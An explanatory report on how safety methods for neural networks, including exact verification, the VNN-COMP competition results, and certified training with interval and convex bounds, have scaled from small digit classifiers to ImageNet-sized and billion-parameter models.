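# How safety methods first shown on tiny neural networks have fared on larger models

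## What it means for a safety method to scale

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules written by a person. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers what the network will do with an untested input. Since about 2010 researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit, or prove, what a network can do. Some check a finished network against a written requirement (verification). Others train a network so that proofs about its answers become possible (certified robustness), or constrain the training itself, for instance by limiting how much a model may retain about any one person in its data (constrained training).

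Most of these methods first worked at toy scale, on a network or task far smaller than those in practical use, such as a classifier for handwritten digits. Such a demonstration shows that the idea can work, but not that it will still work on a network a thousand or a million times larger. Results at larger scales have varied a good deal from method to method. Comparing them requires agreeing on what "larger" means and which results must still hold on the larger network.

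### Networks and adversarial examples

A network consists of layers of units. The input layer holds values such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in the next layer multiplies these values by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write the computation of layer i as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ holds the layer's values, Wᵢ its weights and Bᵢ its biases. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. In a classifier, the last layer usually gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

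ReLUs cause much of the difficulty in proving properties of neural networks. For example, a network with one input x might have two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output the first value minus the second. The output always equals x, but a proof by cases has to treat positive and negative x separately. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ such cases. Exact verification is NP-complete, which roughly means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows extremely quickly with the size of the network.

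The flaw that set off most of this research is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The choice of perturbation matters because random noise of the same size usually does not cause an error.

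Two groups found the flaw independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated evasion as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013. The attacker follows the slope of the classifier's "malicious" score downhill in steps, staying within a fixed distance of the starting point. They began with what they called a toy example, a simple linear classifier that distinguished a handwritten 3 from a 7, and then moved to a detector of malicious PDF files. In the PDF test, the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them, and five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time.

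Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by straight-line distance, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. On one small digit network, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. They also found adversarial examples for AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, and for a classifier built on a network of about a billion parameters.

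The attack worked on both digit classifiers and a network with a billion parameters within a single paper. Defences have been much harder to scale, in good part because an attacker needs only one point near an image that the model misclassifies, while a guarantee has to cover every point near it.

### Robustness tested and robustness proved

A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. The number ε is called the perturbation radius, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Papers often state radii in 255ths, since image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value in the picture to move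 by up to eight steps at once. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a single value to move by up to 36 steps, or all 3,072 values of a small colour image to move by about two thirds of a step each.

There are two ways to find out whether a network has this property. One is to attack it and count how often the attacks fail, which gives its empirical robustness. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that this count is only an upper bound on the network's true robustness and depends on which attacks existed at the time. This problem had already appeared in the PDF experiments, where neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked. A neural network's score is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped. When they added a term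 that drew the altered file towards typical harmless files, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

The other way is to produce a certificate, a proof that the answer stays the same for every input within the radius. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the property holds, but it is usually much faster. Soundness can be hard to achieve in practice. Katz and colleagues ran their verifier with ordinary rounded computer arithmetic and added checks on the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this fell short of a guarantee. Other certificates are probabilistic by design and have a stated chance of being wrong, commonly 0.1%.

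Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool yet offer no way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify because simple geometry gives the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. They add that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network calls a cat a dog, a certificate only shows that it will do the same for every nearby picture.

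For this reason, the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, 60 of these withstand every attack tried, and a sound verifier certifies 40. The clean accuracy is 90%, the empirical robustness is 60%, and the certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better verifier can raise the lower one, with no change to the network.

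### Datasets and model sizes

The field has used three image collections as benchmarks. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains small colour pictures of things like aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet is far bigger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes for the yearly contest built on it, and *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives the picture size as 256 × 256 pixels.

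| Dataset | Picture | Numbers per picture | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 1,000 |

An ImageNet picture has 64 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 picture and about 250 times as many as an MNIST digit. The number of classes also matters, because a certificate has to show that the predicted class keeps a higher score than every other class. There are nine other classes on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet, some of them nearly indistinguishable from the predicted one.

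The networks have grown by a larger factor than the pictures. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated verifiers before 2017 could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. They tested their own method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs (such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed), five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. If the layers are of equal width, each network has about 13,000 parameters. A network with a billion parameters is some 75,000 times larger. Though small, the aircraft networks had a practical purpose. Engineers had built them to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which might have been too big for certified avionics hardware.

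### The axes of growth

Besides parameter count, the figure given in paper titles, a safety method can scale in at least four other ways, each with its own difficulties.

One way a network can be larger is in its number of inputs. Verifying a network with 196,608 inputs is a different kind of problem from verifying one with five, even if both have the same number of units, because an attacker can change the input in many more directions. The simplest example is a linear score. If every input can change by up to ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has one term per input, so with about 200,000 inputs, changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the score.

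The perturbation radius is another measure of scale. Katz and colleagues checked the robustness of a single aircraft network around five points at several radii. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. Certified accuracy also falls as the radius grows. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey whose list of best results was later extended to August 2022, gives 68.2% as the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 40.06% at 8/255. On ImageNet the best figure was 38.2% at 1/255, and no published method had got above zero at the larger radius listed.

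To scale, a method must also handle the architecture of larger models, meaning the kinds of layer they contain. Many early methods assumed plain layers of ReLUs. Language models depend on attention, an operation that uses the input itself to determine how much weight each part of it receives. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant (the most by which a function can magnify a change in its input), so methods that rely on such a constant cannot be applied to it without modification.

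The last axis is the property guaranteed. Robustness around one input is a weak property, and people dispute how much guarantees about such small changes matter in practice. For the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues also proved requirements about the advice given, for instance that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under stated conditions. They proved one such requirement for 42 networks in about three and a half hours of computing. But the verifier ran out of time on a single network of the same size when checking that it never advises a sharp turn if the two aircraft are far apart in height. They also tried to prove a global form of robustness, which covers all inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one. This requires two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they managed it only for small networks.

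Reports of progress tend not to separate these axes. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes the input dimension, the number of classes and usually the size of the network at once, and the radius may shrink without mention.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is a big advance in parameter count but less of one on the other axes. Its certifiable ImageNet classifiers have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of the same type had at most 32 million. They also improve on the certified accuracy of those systems, by up to eight percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 1. But the guarantee is still for the ℓ2 norm, and the smaller of the radii used, 36/255, was already standard for CIFAR-10 in the 2022 results that Li and colleagues collected. The method also needs a special architecture with neither attention nor ordinary convolution, the sliding filter that most image networks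 rely on.

An ℓ2 radius of 1 is also easy to overestimate on a photograph. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of inputs gives the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees. For a 256 × 256 colour picture that root is about 443, so the certificate covers a change of roughly 0.6/255 to every value at once, less than one step of brightness. The network may well withstand larger changes, but the certificate does not show that it can.

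### Scaled, partly scaled, stalled

This report uses three labels to describe how well each method scales. With so many axes, a yes-or-no verdict would leave out too much, and a separate score for every axis would make the methods hard to compare.

- **Scaled:** the method works on inputs of ImageNet size, or on models of a billion parameters, and still delivers its original kind of result. If the first paper offered a proof, the large version must offer a proof too, and not a good record against known attacks.
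- **Partly scaled:** the method reached one of those sizes, but with a weaker result, a smaller radius or a restricted architecture.
- **Stalled:** years of work brought little growth.

These thresholds were chosen for this comparison, and the field has no agreed standard. The first definition uses "or" because some methods apply to text or to the control of machines, where counting pixels makes no sense. The bar is fairly low, because a billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026 and ImageNet was already the standard test for photograph classifiers before most of these methods existed. A higher bar would make the comparison more relevant to present-day systems but less informative about the older methods, many of which nobody has tried at such sizes. "Little growth" is a matter of judgement and depends on how much effort people put in. A method that a handful of researchers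 dropped after two years has not stalled in the same sense as one that a whole community worked on for ten.

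## Exact verification by search

Complete verifiers are possible for ReLU networks because each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. If you fix which units are on, the network becomes a single linear formula, and standard methods can quickly decide whether that formula ever breaks a linear requirement. Verification is then a search over the patterns of on and off units.

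### A network with two ReLUs

Take a network with one input x, which may lie anywhere between −2 and 2, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), with output y = h₁ − 2h₂.

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.25. Two units have four patterns, and each can be checked separately.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
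| on | off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | 2 − x | 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The last pattern is impossible, since x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. In the other three, the output never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the second row would have contained a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many for any computer to list. The search is still feasible because many units cannot switch within the permitted inputs. If x only ranges from 1.5 to 2 in the example, both units are always on and there is one case to check. If x ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the second unit is always off, which leaves two cases. Each unit a verifier can fix in advance halves the number of patterns. Fixing 270 of 300 units would leave 2³⁰, about a billion, and most of those would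 be impossible or easy to rule out in groups.

So the search time depends directly on how many units remain undecided, and only indirectly on the total number of units. A larger perturbation radius lets more units switch and so leaves more of them undecided, which is why the robustness proofs for a single aircraft network took so much longer at larger radii.

### What NP-completeness says about typical networks

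The proof that exact verification is NP-complete, which Katz and colleagues give in an appendix, works by translating logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles, known as 3-SAT, have a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and ask whether some assignment makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then a single ReLU can compute a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

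A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not q" is computed as 1 − q. The network adds up the clause values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A few more ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

The theorem concerns the networks of each size that are hardest to verify. It does not establish whether networks trained on aircraft data or photographs are among them, or how running time grows for the networks people train. Even the translated puzzles can be manageable when they are small. One benchmark in the yearly verification competition consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, written as networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International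 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 tools solved all 100.

The theorem also points to an asymmetry in checking results, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no one knows an equally short way to check that no counterexample exists.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the aircraft networks, delays splitting into cases as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, which starts from a guess and repairs one violated limit at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and allows the two to mismatch temporarily. It repairs these mismatches along with the violated limits, and splits a unit into an on case and an off case only after repairing that unit five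 times.

The paper includes a small example of a network that adds the outputs of two ReLUs. The question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so the algorithm first raises the network's output to 0.5. The hidden units' outputs must add up to that value, so the algorithm raises the first unit's output to 0.5 too. A ReLU can't output 0.5 when its input is 0, so the algorithm also raises that unit's input to 0.5, and the network's input with it. The second unit's input drops to −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. All the conditions now hold, so the algorithm has found a suitable input without a split.

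Reluplex keeps tightening the limits on each variable as it searches, which greatly reduced the splitting needed. On the aircraft networks, named ACAS Xu after the collision-avoidance system they were meant for, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others.

The running times were still long. One requirement was that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a set threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself (the lowest score marks the best action). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking 2.7 hours per network on average, and ran out of time on the other four. It made about 37,000 splits per network, nested 47 deep on average. A full tree of that depth would have some 140 trillion branches, so the search skipped nearly all of them. The longest single proof took 50 hours. Reluplex also took 11 hours to find an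 input for which a network's output was inconsistent with the lookup table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, and two others answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three within about a second and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that these were the three it could solve without splitting. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one question.

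### Mixed-integer programming

Gurobi's failure did not end the use of such solvers, because their speed depends heavily on how the problem is written down. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU with input z and output h, suppose z is known to lie between l (negative) and u (positive), and add a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

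h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

These inequalities force h to equal z when d is 1 and to equal 0 when d is 0. The solver first allows d to be a fraction, which makes the problem easy but permits values of h that the network could never produce. If this looser problem has no counterexample, neither does the network. If it has one, the solver sets one of the switches to 0 and then to 1, and solves the looser problem again each time.

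Letting d be a fraction turns the upper limit on h into a straight line:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With wide limits it runs far above the true curve, and the solver has to split on almost every unit. With narrow limits it stays close, and if l is above 0 or u is below 0, the switch disappears. It is therefore worth doing a lot of work beforehand to find narrow limits for each unit. The α,β-CROWN team, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, still uses a mixed-integer formulation that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake published in 2019, but only for smaller networks and only after computing tight limits by other means.

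### Branch and bound on graphics processors

α,β-CROWN computes limits on the output by bound propagation instead of handing the problem to a general solver. It splits units only where the limits are too loose. The two-unit network shows how this works.

The crudest limits treat each unit separately. Since x is at most 2, h₁ is at most 2, and h₂ is at least 0, so y = h₁ − 2h₂ is at most 2. This is too loose to prove the limit of 1.25 because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single x produces both.

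Linear bounds avoid part of this error by keeping x in the formulas. The straight line from the previous section gives h₁ ≤ 1 + x/2. From below, h₂ ≥ α(x − 1) holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together:

y ≤ 1 + x/2 − 2α(x − 1)

The quality of this bound depends on α. With α = 0 the right-hand side can be as high as 2, and with α = 1 as high as 6. With α = 1/4 the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.5 for every input. A real network has one such slope for each undecided unit. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes, which are the α in its name, all together by gradient ascent, using the gradient of the bound much as training uses the gradient of an error.

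A bound of 1.5 still does not prove the requirement, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, h₁ off and h₁ on. If h₁ is off, x is at most 0, h₂ must be off as well, and y is 0. If h₁ is on, it equals x, and the bound becomes x − 2α(x − 1), which is 1 for every input when α = 1/2. In both cases y is below 1.25. One split was enough, whereas a full listing had four patterns. Splitting a problem and discarding the parts whose bounds already settle the question is called branch and bound.

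In the example, "h₁ is on" means that x is positive, which shrinks the range of inputs. For a unit many layers in, requiring its input z to be positive restricts the network's inputs to an irregular region that no simple range describes. α,β-CROWN therefore bounds y + βz instead of y, with β at least 0. Because z is positive in this case, any upper limit on y + βz is also an upper limit on y, and the program searches for the β that gives the lowest limit. All of these steps use multiplication of large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very fast, so the verifier can work on many branches at once.

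Later versions added more ways to tighten the bounds, including inequalities that link several units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the team's description of another, which discards parts of the input range that the search has already settled. The team says this more than halved the problem size and running time on networks that certify a controller's stability.

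The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a baseline tool that does no splitting, so its results show how much splitting contributes. It searches for an input that violates the requirement, then tries linear bounds with tuned slopes, and returns no answer if neither works. On the aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 requirements that hold, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved all 139.

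### How far the method has grown

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost and give 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample. The field is growing quickly in participation and variety. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks in 2025, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Scores from different years are not comparable because the participants vote on the benchmarks each time. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for the future include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

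The aircraft networks are the closest to a fixed benchmark because they have not changed since 2017. The competition uses all ten original requirements, for a total of 186 questions, and in 2026 it allowed 116 seconds for each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) answered all 186 questions within the limit. The proof that took Reluplex 50 hours was therefore at least 1,500 times faster. Faster hardware explains only part of this gain, since nnenum, which uses no graphics processor, correctly answered 183 of the questions within the same limit.

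Larger networks give a more mixed picture.

| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

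Since Reluplex, the networks used with this method have grown about ten-thousandfold in parameter count. The largest, the well-known photograph classifier VGG-16, has the best record after the aircraft networks. Its 18 properties differ enormously in how much of the picture may change. Some let a single randomly chosen pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change, so a proof about VGG-16 may cover changes to only one pixel. The benchmark's description does not give the number of inputs that may change for each property, or the size of the changes.

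α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on each of the first 15 properties and about 18 minutes on each of the last three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved only the first 15. This pattern would be expected if most of the properties let only a few pixels vary, which leaves nearly every unit in the network fixed. α,β-CROWN solved all 18, so it also proved properties in which every pixel value may vary, though this took most of the time available. The benchmark dates from 2022, and its network was still the largest in the competition in 2026.

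The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16 and much harder to verify. They have two and three layers, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even at a radius of 1/255, the smallest step in an image file, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of the 200 questions. One reason is that attention multiplies input-dependent values together, so fixing units as on or off no longer leaves a linear formula. The other is that the designers removed pictures that a simple bound could certify and pictures on which an attack succeeded. The solved share of 61.5% therefore covers only the pictures that were harder to settle, not the whole test set.

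Exact verification has partly scaled. It has produced full proofs for ImageNet-sized images, but only for 18 properties of one network, and at least some of those properties allow almost no change to the image. For networks with attention, it remains close to toy scale. Training a network to be certifiable does not remove the problem, since thousands of queries about such networks still time out after 1,000 seconds.

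### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

A complete verifier can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers on the main set of benchmarks, from eight of the 13 tools. A new entry, Agate, gave 955 of them, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and α,β-CROWN one. These figures include both invalid counterexamples and claimed proofs of properties for which a counterexample exists. The false proofs are much more serious because they defeat the purpose of verification.

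Size was not the cause. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors, and nnenum 54, on sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

The true number of false proofs may be higher, because the organisers can only penalise one if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox shows how easily one could go undetected. It samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. It gave over 200 of them on the main benchmarks, and the organisers marked two of its answers wrong. The transformer benchmark has the same weakness. ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, in about a second each, and took the top score there. No tool refuted any of these answers, but the designers had already removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.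 Until someone checks ACT's result independently, the 123 from α,β-CROWN is the safer figure.

The organisers have begun to deal with this. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, and it exposed α,β-CROWN's one error. To allow for rounding, the rules used to accept counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. From 2026, the input must satisfy the original limits exactly.

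A more thorough remedy would be for the verifier to output its proof. The proof for the two-unit network is short. It splits h₁ into two branches, uses α = 1/2 in the branch where h₁ is on, and notes that the output is 0 in the other. A separate program could check this with a few lines of arithmetic, without relying on the verifier. A large network's proof may contain many thousands of branches, but checking it would still take a far simpler program than the search. In 2017, Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a next step. Research on producing them has grown since, but Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

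### A verifier written with AI coding tools

Second place in 2026 went to a new entrant, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. On the main benchmarks, Vibecheck scored 2,279 points against 2,344 for α,β-CROWN, whose underlying methods go back to 2018. It solved 3,108 questions to α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it on those benchmarks. nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, came eleventh.

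This is strong evidence that building a good verifier has become much cheaper, but the results so far do not suggest that verification will reach larger networks sooner. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes in the style of α,β-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". It caught up with α,β-CROWN, the best existing tool, without extending what that tool could do. It solved more questions than α,β-CROWN on only one of the 30 benchmarks, by 178 to 177, and it was behind on the hardest large cases, where it solved 16 of the 18 VGG-16 properties and 111 of the 200 transformer questions.

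Making verifiers easier to build could still affect the growth rate indirectly. If a small team can build a competitive verifier in two months, more people can try new ways of bounding attention or choosing which unit to split, and some of those may work. But the number of undecided units still rises with the size of the network and the radius, however well the verifier is programmed. Catching up with the leading verifiers was also easier than surpassing them, because their methods were already public. Evidence of a faster growth rate would be solutions to problems that no earlier tool could solve, such as deeper transformers or a larger radius on VGG-16.

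## Training against computed output bounds

Verification is difficult when many units are undecided, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent that. Certified training addresses this by changing the network rather than the verifier. Each training step computes bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted changes to a picture, then adjusts the weights to improve those bounds until they can certify the answer.

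Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's scores are. Robustness depends on the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any change within the perturbation radius can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as exact verification, but it lies between two numbers that are easier to compute. An attack finds one harmful input, and the loss on that input is at most the worst case. Sound bounds on the outputs give a loss that is at least the worst case, and certified training minimises this upper bound. If the upper bound is low enough for a picture, no attack within the radius can succeed on that picture. The proof covers only that picture, so researchers still have to run a verifier on each test picture to measure certified accuracy.

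### The interval rule

The simplest bounds come from interval bound propagation, or IBP, which gives every unit a lowest and a highest possible value. Write each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the rule is:

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the table of weights with all minus signs removed. For a ReLU, the ends of the new interval are the ReLU of the old ends. If a unit computes 2u − 3v + 1, with u between 0 and 2 and v between 1 and 2, the input midpoints are 1 and 1.5 and the radii are 1 and 0.5. The new midpoint is 2 − 4.5 + 1 = −1.5, and the new radius is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The result lies between −5 and 2 before the ReLU and between 0 and 2 after it. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

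At the last layer, the program takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. It then computes the loss as if the network had produced those scores.

Interval bounds are sound but often loose, because interval arithmetic treats a layer's inputs as if they could vary independently. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one layer copies x into two units, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows one copy to be 1 while the other is −1, so it bounds the output between −2 and 2.

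Such errors multiply with depth. For example, suppose a layer turns two values u and v into (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Two of these layers in a row return the original u and v, so values that start between −1 and 1 also end there. But the interval rule multiplies the radius by √2 at every layer, giving bounds of −2 to 2 after two layers and −1,024 to 1,024 after 20.

Training can reduce this looseness. For two consecutive linear layers, the true radius is |W₂W₁| r, while the interval rule gives |W₂||W₁| r. The two agree when an input's effects along different paths do not cancel. Minimising the interval loss therefore favours weights with little cancellation, and smaller weights generally. This restricts the functions the network can compute, so it fits the data less well and loses clean accuracy.

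### Convex bounds on small digit networks

The first certified training methods used tighter bounds that took more computation. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) applied one such method to networks with a single hidden layer. They proved that on MNIST, no attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause more than 35% error.

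At about the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017) described a method for deeper networks in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. It replaces the graph of each undecided ReLU with a triangle, whose upper side is the straight line that mixed-integer solvers also use. The outputs that the triangles allow form a convex region containing every output the network can produce. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in that region, the picture has a certificate.

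Checking this requires solving a linear program for every picture and every rival class, which is far too slow to repeat throughout training. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid bound, though not necessarily the best one. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution.

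The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with roughly 165,000 parameters in total. At a radius of 0.1, it reached 98.20% clean and 94.18% certified accuracy. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had 98.93% clean accuracy, but the method could not certify any of its answers. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, the same training lowered clean accuracy from 90.64% to 78.27%.

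The MNIST run took about five hours on one graphics processor and used between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. The triangles require limits for every inner unit, and computing those limits took one pass through the network per input value, plus one per undecided unit. Wong and Kolter called this "completely infeasible" for ImageNet and suggested random projections as a possible remedy.

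Wong and colleagues tried that remedy later in 2018, in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They sent a few dozen random mixtures of the inputs through the network and estimated the limits from the results. This let them apply the method to CIFAR-10, where it reached 68.28% clean accuracy and 53.89% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, the two accuracies fell to 28.67% and 21.78%. Another group that reran the method could not scale it beyond a network of 1.2 million parameters.

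### Why the looser bound trained better

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) went back to plain intervals in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bound propagation (IBP) and two minutes with random projections. IBP was fast enough for them to train a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million parameters, about a hundred times the size of Wong and Kolter's first network.

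IBP was unstable without a gradual start, so Gowal and colleagues began training with a radius of zero and slowly raised it to the target. They also began with the ordinary loss alone and shifted weight to the worst-case loss until the two counted equally. To deal with the x − x problem at the output, they merged the subtraction of class scores into the last layer before computing the bounds. For example, suppose the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h, with h between 0 and 1. Bounding the two scores separately gives a worst case in which the rival scores 2 higher. Subtracting first gives 3h − 2h = h, which is never negative, so the rival cannot score higher.

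The interval-trained network reached 49.49% clean and 32.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, well above the earlier figures. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, interval training raised certified accuracy to 91.95%, from the 56.90% reported by Wong and colleagues. The tighter method still did better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

The interval bounds had become tight because the network had adapted to them. Gowal and colleagues checked their networks with an exact solver. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of test images and the solver certified 32.04%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, 44.12% against 50.02%. Training had constrained the network less at the smaller radius, and the interval bounds could not certify some of its robustness.

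IBP succeeded partly because its speed allowed larger networks and more tuning. But looser bounds also seem easier to train against. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an analysis that attributes this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds. For example, some linear methods use either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z as the lower bound on a ReLU's output, whichever fits more closely. A tiny change to a weight can switch that choice and make the bound jump. IBP's interval endpoints move continuously, which suits training by small steps.

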